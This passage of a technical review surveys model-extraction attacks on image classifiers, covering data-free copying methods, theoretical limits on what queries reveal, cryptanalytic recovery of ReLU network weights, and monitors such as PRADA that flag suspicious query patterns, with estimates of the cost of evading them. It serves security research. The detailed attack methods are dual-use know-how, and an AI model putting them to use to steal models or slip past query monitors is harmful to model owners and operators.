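Each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1, ε is a small step, m is the number of directions, and d is the number of pixel values. Suppose the loss of a two-pixel image is 3x₁ + x₂, so the true gradient is (3, 1). The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a slope of 2.6 and an estimate of (3.12, 4.16). The estimate is far from the true gradient, but a step along it still increases the loss.

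The estimate takes m + 1 queries per image. Measuring the slope for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values separately would take 3,073 queries, so one update of the generator on a batch of 256 images would take about 787,000. A budget of 20 million queries would allow 25 updates and leave almost nothing for training the copy.

Truong and colleagues therefore used one random direction, which brings the cost of an update down to 512 queries. They alternated n_G = 1 generator update with n_S = 5 copy updates, so the share of queries that trained the copy was

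r = n_S / (n_S + (m + 1) n_G)

or 71% with one direction and 31% with ten. A single random direction captures on average only 1/3,072 of the gradient's squared length. Even so, the copy reached 85% accuracy after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. Weak estimates were good enough because each one pointed uphill and their effects accumulated over thousands of updates. When the researchers reversed the direction at random half of the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

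Ten million queries is still 200 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set, and that excludes the queries needed to tune the method's settings. *MAZE* reduced its query count by a factor of 2 to 24 when the outsider had some real data from the target's domain.

### Replacing the target's gradient with a second copy

Finite differences also fail when the target returns only its top label. A tiny change to an image almost never changes that label, so the estimated slope is almost always zero. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes how later methods avoided these estimates by changing what the generator maximises.

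One solution is to train two copies and have the generator maximise the disagreement between them. If they give an image different labels, at least one label must differ from the target's. The gradients come from the outsider's own networks, so updating the generator requires no queries to the target. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the copies' probabilities. If the copies give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.3. If both give 0.6, it is zero, even if the target's label is "dog". The generator therefore gets no reward for finding errors that the copies share.

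Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to make such attacks more stable. Each update to the generator changes its images, and the copy partly forgets what it learned from earlier ones. In their run of DisGUIDE, an earlier method that uses two copies, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An outsider without real test images can't tell when to stop.

Their method, MetaDFME, keeps a main generator that changes slowly. In each round, a temporary version of it takes two gradient steps towards greater disagreement and produces the images. The main generator's weights then move part of the way towards the temporary version's:

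θ_G ← θ_G + ε(θ̂_G − θ_G)

where θ̂_G is the temporary version's weights and ε is now a learning rate. Successive batches of images therefore have more in common. With 10 million queries that returned only labels, MetaDFME reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.8% for DisGUIDE and 95.6% for the ResNet-34 target. Over the last quarter of the budget, the confidence interval for its average accuracy was about half as wide as DisGUIDE's. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 56.4%, still far below the target's 77.3%.

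MetaDFME comes within three percentage points of DFME's published accuracy with half the queries and a more restrictive output format. Both papers measure the copies' accuracy but not their agreement with the target, so they don't show whether the copies reproduce the target's mistakes.

### Searching a diffusion model

A generator with random initial weights produces noise at first, so the copy learns little from the early queries. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) avoids this stage by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator already trained on a vast number of captioned pictures, so even the first query is a realistic image. Stable Diffusion builds each image from a latent, a compressed representation.

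The latent has 16,384 numbers, too many to search directly. The outsider instead searches a much shorter list θ and expands it with a fixed random matrix A, so that z = Aθ is the latent. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next θ to try. It looks for pictures that maximise the entropy of the target's answer,

−Σᵢ Vᵢ(x) log Vᵢ(x)

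because high entropy suggests that the picture lies near a decision boundary. The outsider also slightly varies each latent it selects and queries the resulting pictures, so that the copy can learn the shape of the boundary there.

With 2,000 label-only queries to a ResNet-34 trained on SVHN, *DiMEx* produced a copy that agreed with the target on 52.1% of images. Querying with public photographs gave 45.2%, and Thesia and Suthar's run of DFME gave 35.6%. When the target returned probabilities instead of only labels, agreement for *DiMEx* rose to 65.4%. *DiMEx* had lost its advantage over DFME by 100,000 label-only queries, when it reached 92.4% and DFME reached 94.1%. On CIFAR-10, *DiMEx* reached 41.5% with 2,000 label-only queries and 83.1% with 100,000.

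The label-only results are hard to interpret. If the target returns a single label, the entropy of its answer is zero for every picture, and the published algorithm has no other score for the search to maximise. The early advantage may therefore come mostly from the realism of Stable Diffusion's pictures. Thesia and Suthar don't report a comparison with pictures drawn at random from the same generator, which would show how much the search contributes.

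### Optimising each image separately

*ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) again uses finite differences, but without a generator. It starts from a smooth random pattern of colour and changes it until the target assigns it to a chosen class with a probability of 0.999, or until 2,000 steps have passed. *DiMEx* instead seeks images on which the target's prediction is uncertain.

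Each step uses eight random directions and therefore nine queries. The method draws each direction as a coarse 4 × 4 pattern per colour and enlarges it to the size of the image. This reduces the number of independent values in a direction from 3,072 to 48, so eight directions span about a sixth of the dimensions instead of 0.3%. Once the target's confidence reaches 0.5, the method switches to 8 × 8 patterns to make finer changes.

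To copy a ResNet-34 with 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the researchers made 40,000 images using 36.1 million queries, or about 900 per image. They used another 8 million queries to get the target's raw scores for altered versions of the images while training the copy, which reached 88.0% accuracy. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.6 cut the queries for making the images to 15.7 million and the copy's accuracy to 82.5%. The number of queries also depends heavily on the target. For a small MNIST network, making 24,000 images took 342 million queries, and the copy reached 97.4% accuracy.

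DFME reported the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 88%, with fewer than half the queries. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the copy on real images after every pass through the training data and reported the best result, which an outsider without such images couldn't do. They present the method as a way to compress a model whose training data are unavailable, and the number of queries matters less for an owner querying its own model.

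### Why published results are hard to compare

Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers for their review of copying attacks and analysed the 47 on image classifiers. Few of the 47 state explicitly what the attacker knows and can do, and only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with one another. Some combinations of data, output format and other conditions have never been studied, and a quarter have appeared in only one or two papers.

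Even results for the same method can differ enormously. The table shows what four papers report for DFME against ResNet-34 targets on CIFAR-10. One of the papers is *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Reported by | Output format | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | 89.9% accuracy |
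| Nguyen and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | 59.1% accuracy |
| Thesia and Suthar | Top label | 100,000 | 85.2% agreement |
| Shi and colleagues | Top label | 5,000 | 10.5% accuracy |

The first two rows differ by 31 points at the same budget. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues didn't rescale the target's images to the generator's output range, reasoning that an outsider would rarely know the target's range. In the third row, Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries with probabilities to reach 85% accuracy, which is surprising because it is a hundred times the budget for a similar result with labels. Accuracy and agreement are different measures, but that can hardly explain such a gap. The claim that a new method outperforms DFME therefore depends on whose version of DFME it was compared with.

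A copy can also score highly while learning little from the target. Shi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and trained the copy on the resulting pictures before querying the target. The copy reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no queries and 81.5% with 5,000 label-only queries, so nearly all its accuracy at that point came from the generated pictures and their prompts. With 200,000 queries, it reached 87.9%.

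Measuring agreement doesn't remove this problem. If two classifiers have accuracies a and b, both must give the correct label on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the images. The target's accuracy was 93.9%, so a network with 80.6% accuracy that had never queried the target would agree with it on at least 74.5% of the test images. *DiMEx* reached only 68.9% on a comparable CIFAR-10 target after 10,000 label-only queries. To measure what the queries contributed, a study has to report the copy's agreement both before the first query and after the last.

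### Whether optimised queries are worth the cost

Studies of data-free methods already contain evidence for using natural images. Truong and colleagues also queried their CIFAR-10 target with photographs from CIFAR-100, and the copy reached 93.5% accuracy, 5 points more than DFME reached with 20 million queries. Other image sets worked much less well, with accuracy of at most 66.6% for house numbers and 37.2% for handwritten digits. CIFAR-100 is an unusually good match because it comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10, though its classes are different.

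In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tested the main factors under the same conditions. They trained three CIFAR-10 targets and attacked each in 180 ways, using only the top label returned for each query. The queries came from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (a public collection of photographs in the same ten classes) or Stable Diffusion. The researchers picked images at random or used one of three optimisation strategies: active learning, adversarial augmentation (which alters images using the copy's gradients), or both together.

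The table gives the percentage agreement between a ResNet-18 copy and a ResNet-34 target. The "optimised" columns show the best strategy at each budget, so the comparison slightly favours optimisation.

| Queries | CIFAR-10, random | CINIC-10, random | CINIC-10, optimised | Generated, random | Generated, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 66.3 | 68.2 |
| 5,000 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 69.5 | 74.2 |
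| 10,000 | 91.0 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 73.4 | 78.6 |
| 20,000 | 92.4 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 76.2 | 78.8 |

The source of the images mattered more than the strategy for choosing them. At 10,000 queries, replacing generated pictures with public photographs raised agreement by 11 points, while optimising the choice of photographs added 1.3 points. Five thousand random photographs from CINIC-10 did better than 20,000 optimised generated pictures.

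On CINIC-10, optimisation raised agreement by 0.4 to 1.3 points at every budget up to 45,000 queries. Interpolating between the random results suggests that 10,000 optimised queries did as well as about 14,000 random ones. The reduction in queries was much larger for generated pictures, where 10,000 optimised queries gave higher agreement than 45,000 random ones, which reached 77.3%. One likely reason is that many generated pictures are easy and resemble one another, so a random choice wastes more queries.

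With 10,000 generated pictures, active learning improved agreement with all three targets by 3 to 5 points. Adversarial augmentation, which is closest to the method of Papernot and colleagues, changed agreement by between −3.8 and +2.8 points. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, even active learning sometimes made the copy worse. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a copy trained on so few answers can't yet be used to identify which images would be valuable.

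Testing on generated pictures can also lead the outsider to overrate its copy. After 1,000 random queries, the copy in the table agreed with the target on 91% of held-out generated pictures but on only 66% of real test images. Testing on CINIC-10 photographs understated the agreement, because they are harder than those in CIFAR-10, so the outsider would stop later than necessary.

### How much the copy's architecture matters

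Knowing the target's architecture helped little. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a ResNet-18 copy agreed with the ResNet-34 target on 82.5% of images, while a ResNet-34 copy agreed on 78.7%. With 45,000 queries, the figures were 93.4% and 93.5%. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend matching the copy's size to the amount and difficulty of the outsider's data. On the harder CINIC-10 photographs, the larger ResNet-34 mostly did better.

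Starting from pre-trained weights may have mattered far more. Both ResNet copies began with weights pre-trained on ImageNet, while a smaller network, SimpleNet, began with random ones. SimpleNet agreed with the same target on 51.0% of images after 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 91.4% after 45,000. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

This complicates the claim in *Attackers Can Do Better* that a data-free attack with 10,000 queries can perform about as well as earlier attacks with millions. That attack's copy had already learned from ImageNet photographs, and its queries came from a generator trained on real pictures, while DFME had neither advantage. With 10,000 random generated pictures, SimpleNet agreed with the target on only 43.5% of images.

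Copies also learned the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. A ResNet-34 copy trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries gave the target's label on 98.4% of the images that the target classified correctly, but on only 21.1% of those it misclassified. Since the target was 93.6% accurate, the overall agreement was

0.936 × 0.984 + 0.064 × 0.211 ≈ 0.935

The agreement is therefore close to the target's accuracy, and an accurate target is easier to copy. The result also fits Godinot and colleagues' finding that shared mistakes revealed stolen weights more reliably than they revealed copies trained on labels.

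### When to optimise

An outsider with plenty of public photographs in the right classes should therefore start with those and a pre-trained network. Active learning then adds a modest improvement, which is worthwhile if queries cost more than retraining the copy between rounds. Training a generator from scratch makes sense only when there are no suitable photographs and no ready-made generator can produce them. Published attacks of this kind mostly need millions of queries. All the targets in *Attackers Can Do Better* were CIFAR-10 classifiers, for which suitable photographs are easy to find. The best approach may be different for medical or industrial images, but none of these experiments tests this.

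## What theory says a set of answers can determine

Each experiment so far measured how much one method learned from a set of answers. Mathematical results can show the minimum number of answers any method needs, and whether any number would be enough.

### Counting the possible answers

An outsider can't distinguish more targets than there are possible sequences of answers. If each answer takes one of k values and the outsider sends m queries, there are at most kᵐ sequences. Distinguishing N possibilities therefore requires

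kᵐ ≥ N

The design options in the digit experiments of Oh and colleagues combine into 18,144 configurations, not counting random seeds. With ten possible labels, four queries allow only 10,000 sequences of answers and five allow 100,000, so identifying the configuration takes at least five queries. Choosing each image after seeing the previous answer doesn't lower this minimum, because every answer still has only ten possible values. If all configurations are equally likely, even the best strategy with four queries would identify the right one at most 55% of the time (10,000 in 18,144).

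Five queries is an optimistic estimate because it assumes that each label carries 3.3 bits, which is true only if all ten labels are equally likely. Identifying the configuration takes 14.1 bits. A typical network in those experiments was 98.6% accurate, so its label for a random digit carries at most about 0.15 bits. The outsider would need at least 94 random digits to collect 14.1 bits, and some of that information would concern the random seed instead of the configuration. If an image split the networks evenly among the ten labels, its label could carry as much information as the labels of 22 random digits.

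The same arithmetic shows why recovering weights takes so many more queries than inferring a property. A digit network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and an output layer has about 100,000 parameters. Specifying each one to 20 binary digits takes about 2 million bits, so an outsider who receives 3.3 bits per label needs at least 600,000 queries. Building an approximate copy can take far fewer queries because the copy doesn't have to reproduce the weights.

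Noise raises the minimum. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, analyse methods that hide random parts of an input and query a model to find out which features drive its output. They treat the queries as messages over a noisy communication channel. Suppose the unknown quantity contains H bits and an answer can carry at most C bits about it. If the outsider sends T queries and H/T exceeds C, the probability of error is at least

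1 − e^(−AT)

where A is a positive constant that depends on the noise. This holds for adaptive queries too. Their theorem concerns explanations, but the reasoning carries over to classifiers. With yes/no answers that are always right, distinguishing 18,144 configurations takes at least 15 queries. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each carries 0.53 bits and the minimum for near-certain identification rises to about 27. In Karakaya and Ercetin's experiments, standard methods still failed at some query budgets where reliable recovery was possible in principle.

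### Networks with smooth activations

Weights can take infinitely many values, so we can't prove by counting that a finite set of probes is enough to determine a network. Sarangi and colleagues prove that a finite set is enough when the activation function is analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Tanh and the logistic function are examples. If such a network has q parameters, then for almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes, two settings of the weights that give the same answers to all the probes give the same answers to every input. The exceptions have zero volume, so probes drawn at random from a continuous distribution work with probability 1.

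The proof considers pairs of weight settings, θ₁ and θ₂. Describing a pair takes 2q numbers, so the pairs fill a space with 2q dimensions. A probe p fails to separate a pair when

G(θ₁, θ₂; p) = ‖f(p; θ₁) − f(p; θ₂)‖² = 0

Two models that compute different functions may still give the same answers to every probe used so far. Each additional generic probe reduces the dimension of the set of such pairs by at least one. After 2q probes only isolated pairs can remain, and one more probe removes them. The Finite Witness Theorem, an earlier result by Amir and colleagues, makes this argument rigorous.

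A made-up network with one parameter, f(x) = sin(θx), shows the three steps. A probe at x = 1 can't separate two values of θ that differ by a multiple of 2π or add up to an odd multiple of π. These pairs form lines in the plane of all pairs. A second probe at x = √2 leaves only isolated points on those lines, such as the pair −2.03 and 4.25, which both give −0.90 at the first probe and −0.27 at the second. A third probe at x = √3 separates all the remaining pairs, giving 0.37 and 0.88 for this one.

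No general guarantee could use many fewer than 2q + 1 probes. For networks with one hidden layer and sine activations, Sarangi and colleagues found whole ranges of probe positions where 2q − 2 probes fail.

For the network with 100,000 parameters, the theorem requires about 200,000 probes if the activations are analytic. If the outsider could also read the hidden layer, 785 probes would be enough for almost all weight settings with an activation such as tanh. ProbeGen ranked networks by accuracy with only 16 to 128 probes, because ranking requires far less information than determining the whole function.

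Sarangi and colleagues also prove that a metamodel can use the 2q + 1 answers to approximate any continuous property of the function as closely as desired. However, the property must depend on the function alone. If two networks trained with different batch sizes compute the same function, no answers can distinguish them. The theorem applies to networks that share one fixed architecture, so it doesn't guarantee that an outsider can identify an unknown architecture.

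### Why no fixed set of probes works for ReLU

ReLU has a corner at zero, so it isn't analytic, and the guarantee fails completely. For any finite set of probes, Sarangi and colleagues construct two different ReLU networks that give the same answer to every probe. Each needs only three hidden units:

g(x) = ReLU(x − c + ε) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − ε)

This "hat" function is zero up to c − ε, rises to a height of ε at c, and is zero again from c + ε onwards. Suppose the probes are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Hats centred at 0.6 with ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.02 are both zero at all five probes, but their values at 0.6 are 0.05 and 0.02. With more probes, the hats only have to be narrower. Analytic functions can't have this shape because an analytic function that is zero throughout an interval is zero everywhere.

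What remains possible is approximate identification. Suppose the outsider draws N probes at random from some distribution of inputs. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the family that matches the target on all the probes differs from it on at most a fraction ε of inputs, if

N ≥ (6/ε) · [ qL ln(48eL(H + 1)/ε) + ln(2/δ) ]

Here ε is a share of inputs, not the width of a hat. L is the number of layers, including the output layer, and H is the number of hidden units. The weights and inputs must lie within fixed limits.

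If a network differs from the target on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that 1,000 random probes all miss the difference is below 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. There are infinitely many such networks, but on N probes they can produce only finitely many patterns of agreement and disagreement with the target, because each ReLU is either on or off, and once these states are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights. The proof works because the number of patterns grows only as a power of N, while the chance of missing a difference shrinks exponentially, so a large enough N rules out every network that differs too much.

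For a network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula for this guarantee gives about 412 million probes, though fewer might be enough. Even with that many, the 1% of inputs that the guarantee doesn't cover could include the ones the outsider cares about. For example, images with a backdoor trigger may be so rare under the chosen distribution that random probes never include one.

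### Recovering a ReLU network by finding its kinks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered a ReLU network of this size almost exactly with about 600,000 queries. The impossibility result still holds, because it concerns one fixed set of probes that must work for every network. Carlini and colleagues chose each query using earlier answers and assumed that the outsider knows the architecture. Once the outsider has found the kinks of all 32 hidden units, no unit is left to form an undetected hat.

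Their method is easiest to follow on an invented network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 2) − ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)

The first unit switches on along the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 2 and the second along x₁ + 3x₂ = 2. f is linear between these lines. The outsider knows there are two hidden units but not where the lines are.

To find the first line, the outsider keeps x₂ at 0 and moves x₁ from 0 to 1. Two nearby queries give the slope at any point. The slope is 0 at x₁ = 0 and 6 at x₁ = 1, so a unit must switch on in between. At 0.5 the slope is still 0 and at 0.75 it is 6, so the kink lies between those points. Repeatedly halving the interval locates it at x₁ = 2/3.

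When the input crosses the line at (2/3, 0), the slope in the x₁ direction changes by 6 and the slope in the x₂ direction changes by 2. These changes are the unit's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight, so the incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. The outsider can take them to be 3 and 1, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves f unchanged. The unit's input is zero at this point, so its bias is then −(3 · 2/3 + 1 · 0) = −2. A search along the other axis finds the second unit.

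The outsider still has to find which side of its line each unit is active on, since weights of −3 and −1 with a bias of 2 would give the same line. Starting from (2/3, 0), a step of (0.375, −0.125) raises 3x₁ + x₂ by 1 without changing x₁ + 3x₂. This step raises f by 2, while the opposite step leaves f unchanged, so the first unit is active where 3x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2. Once both hidden units are known, the output is a linear function of known quantities, so the outsider can solve for the output layer's weights.

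A hat would defeat this search. The slope is zero on both sides of it, so the outsider would conclude that the slope doesn't change in between. Adaptive queries therefore don't remove the impossibility in the worst case, since a sufficiently narrow hat can fit between any finite set of query points. The search succeeded in the experiments, presumably because real networks rarely contain slope changes that cancel exactly.

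In deeper networks, a kink can come from any layer. Carlini and colleagues first treat every kink as if it came from the first layer. Kinks from the same first-layer unit give the same weights, while kinks from deeper layers give inconsistent results, which the outsider discards. After recovering the first layer, the outsider can compute its outputs and repeat the search on the next. On average, half the units in a layer are off for a given input, so their outgoing weights have no effect there. The outsider therefore has to combine partial results from several kinks.

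The table shows the results, with each network described by its number of inputs, the widths of its hidden layers and its number of outputs, in that order.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 65,500 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
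| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The network with 100,480 parameters was a digit classifier, and recovering it took less than an hour. The attacks used between 24 and 334 queries per parameter, compared with about two in the theorem for analytic networks. This is partly because the theorem guarantees only that the answers determine the function, and gives no practical way to calculate the weights from them. Carlini and colleagues use extra queries to make each calculation simple.

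### Deeper networks, label-only answers and smooth activations

Two obstacles limited the original method to small networks. The first was finding the active side of every unit, which in general took exponential computation until *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced it to polynomial. The second was recovering the weights up to sign, which no earlier work had managed beyond three layers, according to *Navigating the Deep* (2025). The equations for a unit's weights sometimes had too few independent conditions, and the outsider could mistake kinks from deeper layers for those of the layer under study. *Navigating the Deep* introduced remedies for both of these weight-recovery problems.

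An outsider who sees only labels, not numerical outputs, can search along the classifier's decision boundary. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) was the first to recover functionally equivalent networks this way. Its experiments covered networks with up to 100,000 parameters and took at most several hours on one processor core.

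Label-only recovery gets harder as networks get deeper, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether the effort required remains polynomial. It examines how the number of boundary points found for each unit depends on how often the unit switches. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) recovered trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of random inputs. The method missed units that never or almost never switch on, which is the narrow-hat problem in practice. Collecting the boundary points still took many queries.

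*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that smooth activations don't provide effective protection against such attacks, even though they have no kinks. According to the abstract of a 2025 talk on this work at NTU in Singapore, the method applies to activations that become nearly linear outside a narrow region. GELU, SiLU and the sigmoid all do so, and from a distance each looks like a rounded kink.

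### Answers that contain a gradient

Some services return an explanation with each prediction. The most revealing kind is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, which gives the outsider one slope per pixel instead of having to estimate slopes one direction at a time. In the example with two hidden units, the gradient is (0, 0) on one side of the first line and (6, 2) on the other, so two queries, one on each side, are enough to find the ratio of the unit's incoming weights, however many pixels there are.

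Milli and colleagues proved that a single gradient reveals the weights of a linear model, according to *SoK*, a review of attacks that use explanations (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026). For a ReLU network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units, the number of gradient queries needed grows in proportion to h log h, under certain independence assumptions. If the queries return labels instead, the number needed grows at least in proportion to dh. For 784 inputs and 128 hidden units, h log h is about 620 and dh is about 100,000, although the formulas leave out constant factors.

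Experiments show similar savings for approximate copies. On MNIST, Milli and colleagues' copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. MEGEX trains a generator much as DFME does, but uses the returned gradients instead of estimating them. It reached 81.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while the MEGEX researchers' own run of DFME used 20 million.

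Weaker explanations, such as maps of the important image regions, help less. In one study that kept the rest of the attack the same, these maps raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues argue that "black-box" is too broad a label for comparing such attacks. A service can hide its weights and still return gradients that make the weights easy to recover.

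### The chance that a query is uninformative

Predicting a property doesn't require the weights, so the number of queries can be much smaller. Helm and colleagues estimate it by breaking down the difference between two models' responses to a query q:

d²(f(q), f′(q)) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ(q) φ_ℓ(f, f′)

This is called the discriminative factorization. The sum covers r respects in which models can differ. φ_ℓ(f, f′) measures how much models f and f′ differ in respect ℓ, and α_ℓ(q), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the query q reveals that difference. If the models differ in their knowledge of politics, α_ℓ(q) might be near 1 for a question about an election and 0 for a question about cooking.

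Their bound on the risk of failure, meaning chance-level prediction, depends on how often a random query is blind to a respect, with α_ℓ(q) = 0. If ρ is the largest of these probabilities, the risk stays at or below δ when the outsider sends

m = ⌈ ln(δ/2r) / ln ρ ⌉

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula divides δ by 2 because it reserves half the permitted risk for errors caused by having too few labelled models. With r = 3 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln(0.05/6) = −4.79. If ρ = 0.8, the denominator is −0.223 and the outsider needs 22 queries. If better probes reduce ρ to 0.5, the denominator becomes −0.693 and 7 queries are enough.

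These numbers guarantee only that better-than-chance prediction is possible. A stronger theorem brings the error close to the lowest achievable with full knowledge of the models' responses, but it requires different responses to always have different numerical representations.

In simulations where the factorization held exactly, the failure rate fell exponentially as the number of queries grew, as the bound predicts. More queries did not help when models could differ in ten respects, all of which mattered for the classification. There were then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types of model but only 100 labelled models, and the failure rate stayed near 50% at every query budget tested.

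The experiments with real systems all used language models. Besides the fine-tuning task, Helm and colleagues tried in one task to detect a one-sentence instruction to favour natural, time-tested remedies and products, and in another to find out whether a system could retrieve restricted company documents. They estimated r = 1 in all three tasks, even though the restricted documents covered two subjects, finance and personnel.

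Their procedure sorted queries into informative and uninformative ones better than chance, but it matched the intended division only loosely, scoring between 0.15 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The selection was still useful in the document task, where ten queries from the informative group brought the error close to zero, while about twenty from the other group left it above 10%. One reason for the loose match is that few queries are completely uninformative. The formula counts weak and strong signals the same, so it can't measure the benefit of making an already informative image more informative, which query tuning often does.

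### Rounding, noise and the cost of good probes

The theorems about weights and the early recovery attacks treat inputs and outputs as exact or nearly exact numbers. Carlini and colleagues assumed 64-bit arithmetic, and even then an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second. This could make the third layer impossible to recover until they added a step that refines the earlier layers.

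Many networks run at 16-bit precision, where neighbouring values near 1 are about 0.001 apart. In the two-unit example, a step of 10⁻⁶ across a slope of 6 changes the output by 0.000006, which is lost to rounding. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes, partly because of this rounding, that the existing polynomial-time attacks do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies.

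Rounding doesn't always protect a network. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on rounded outputs that measures slopes over longer steps. A step of 0.01 would change the output in the example by 0.06, which is easy to see at 16-bit precision. But a longer step is more likely to cross a second kink. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) also avoids tiny steps, but does so by fitting a wider ReLU network to the answers and using that network's kinks as a starting point for recovering the target's.

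An operator can also add random noise to the answers. The outsider can average repeated answers, but reducing the noise by a factor of 1,000 takes a million repetitions of every measurement. If the operator always adds the same noise to the answer for a given image, repetition doesn't help.

None of the bounds includes the computation needed to find good probes. In the worked example, reducing ρ from 0.8 to 0.5 saves 15 queries to the target. Oh and colleagues trained thousands of shadow models to optimise their images, which would not be worthwhile just to save 15 queries to a single cheap service. It could be worthwhile if the outsider can reuse the images on many targets, or if the operator blocks accounts after a handful of suspicious queries.

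## Tests of whether monitors notice the probes

An operator who monitors incoming queries may notice unusual ones. Oh and colleagues remark in an appendix that kennen-io extracts more information than natural images do but is easier to detect, because its images lie outside the range of ordinary digits. They add that kennen-i may be unrealistic for an outsider who has to stay unnoticed. These are reasonable guesses, but they did not test a monitor on either kind of image. Nearly all later measurements concern copying attacks.

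A monitor's detection rate is the share of attack queries, or attacking accounts, that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest ones that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

### Images that look unusual on their own

The simplest monitors score each image separately. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative model on legitimate images and uses it to compute the log-likelihood of each incoming image, a measure of how typical the image is. The monitor blocks any image that scores below a threshold. The method was designed for intrusion detection in energy networks, but the paper tests it on CIFAR-10 against images generated by *MAZE* and DisGUIDE. In a sample of ten images, the five real photographs scored between 8,479 and 16,886, and the five *MAZE*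 images scored between −1,504 and −1,349.

The full test used 200 attack pictures each from MAZE and DisGUIDE, and 200 photographs. FlowGuard caught 96.5% of the MAZE pictures and all the DisGUIDE ones, but it also flagged 17% of the photographs. DisGUIDE's pictures scored so much lower than the photographs that a lower threshold would have avoided most of those false alarms. The scores of MAZE pictures overlapped more with those of photographs (AUC 0.92). Schwarzer and colleagues ran each condition once and did not test an attacker who knew about the monitor. They also note that generative models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, so an operator has to check whether high or low scores indicate an attack.

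### Distances between an account's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor that compares each account's queries with one another. For each new image, the monitor records the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same account that received the same label. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to be roughly normally distributed for honest users. The monitor uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic to measure how well the distances fit a normal distribution, and raises an alarm when the statistic falls below a threshold.

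Images made by following a copy's gradient leave a clear trace in these distances. The method of Papernot and colleagues changes every pixel by the same amount λ. On MNIST, with 784 pixels and λ = 0.1, each new image therefore lies

λ√784 = 2.8

from the image it came from, before clipping. Many distances pile up around one value, which doesn't happen with a user's own photographs. *PRADA* detected this attack on a digit classifier after 120 queries, only 20 of them synthetic. The researchers estimated that an attacker who knew every detail of the monitor would need at least three to ten times as many additional queries to avoid it.

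Honest users can also have unusual distances between their queries. On traffic signs, *PRADA* missed one attack until the researchers made the threshold stricter. This caused many false alarms for a simulated driver whose car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

### Comparing recent queries with the training data

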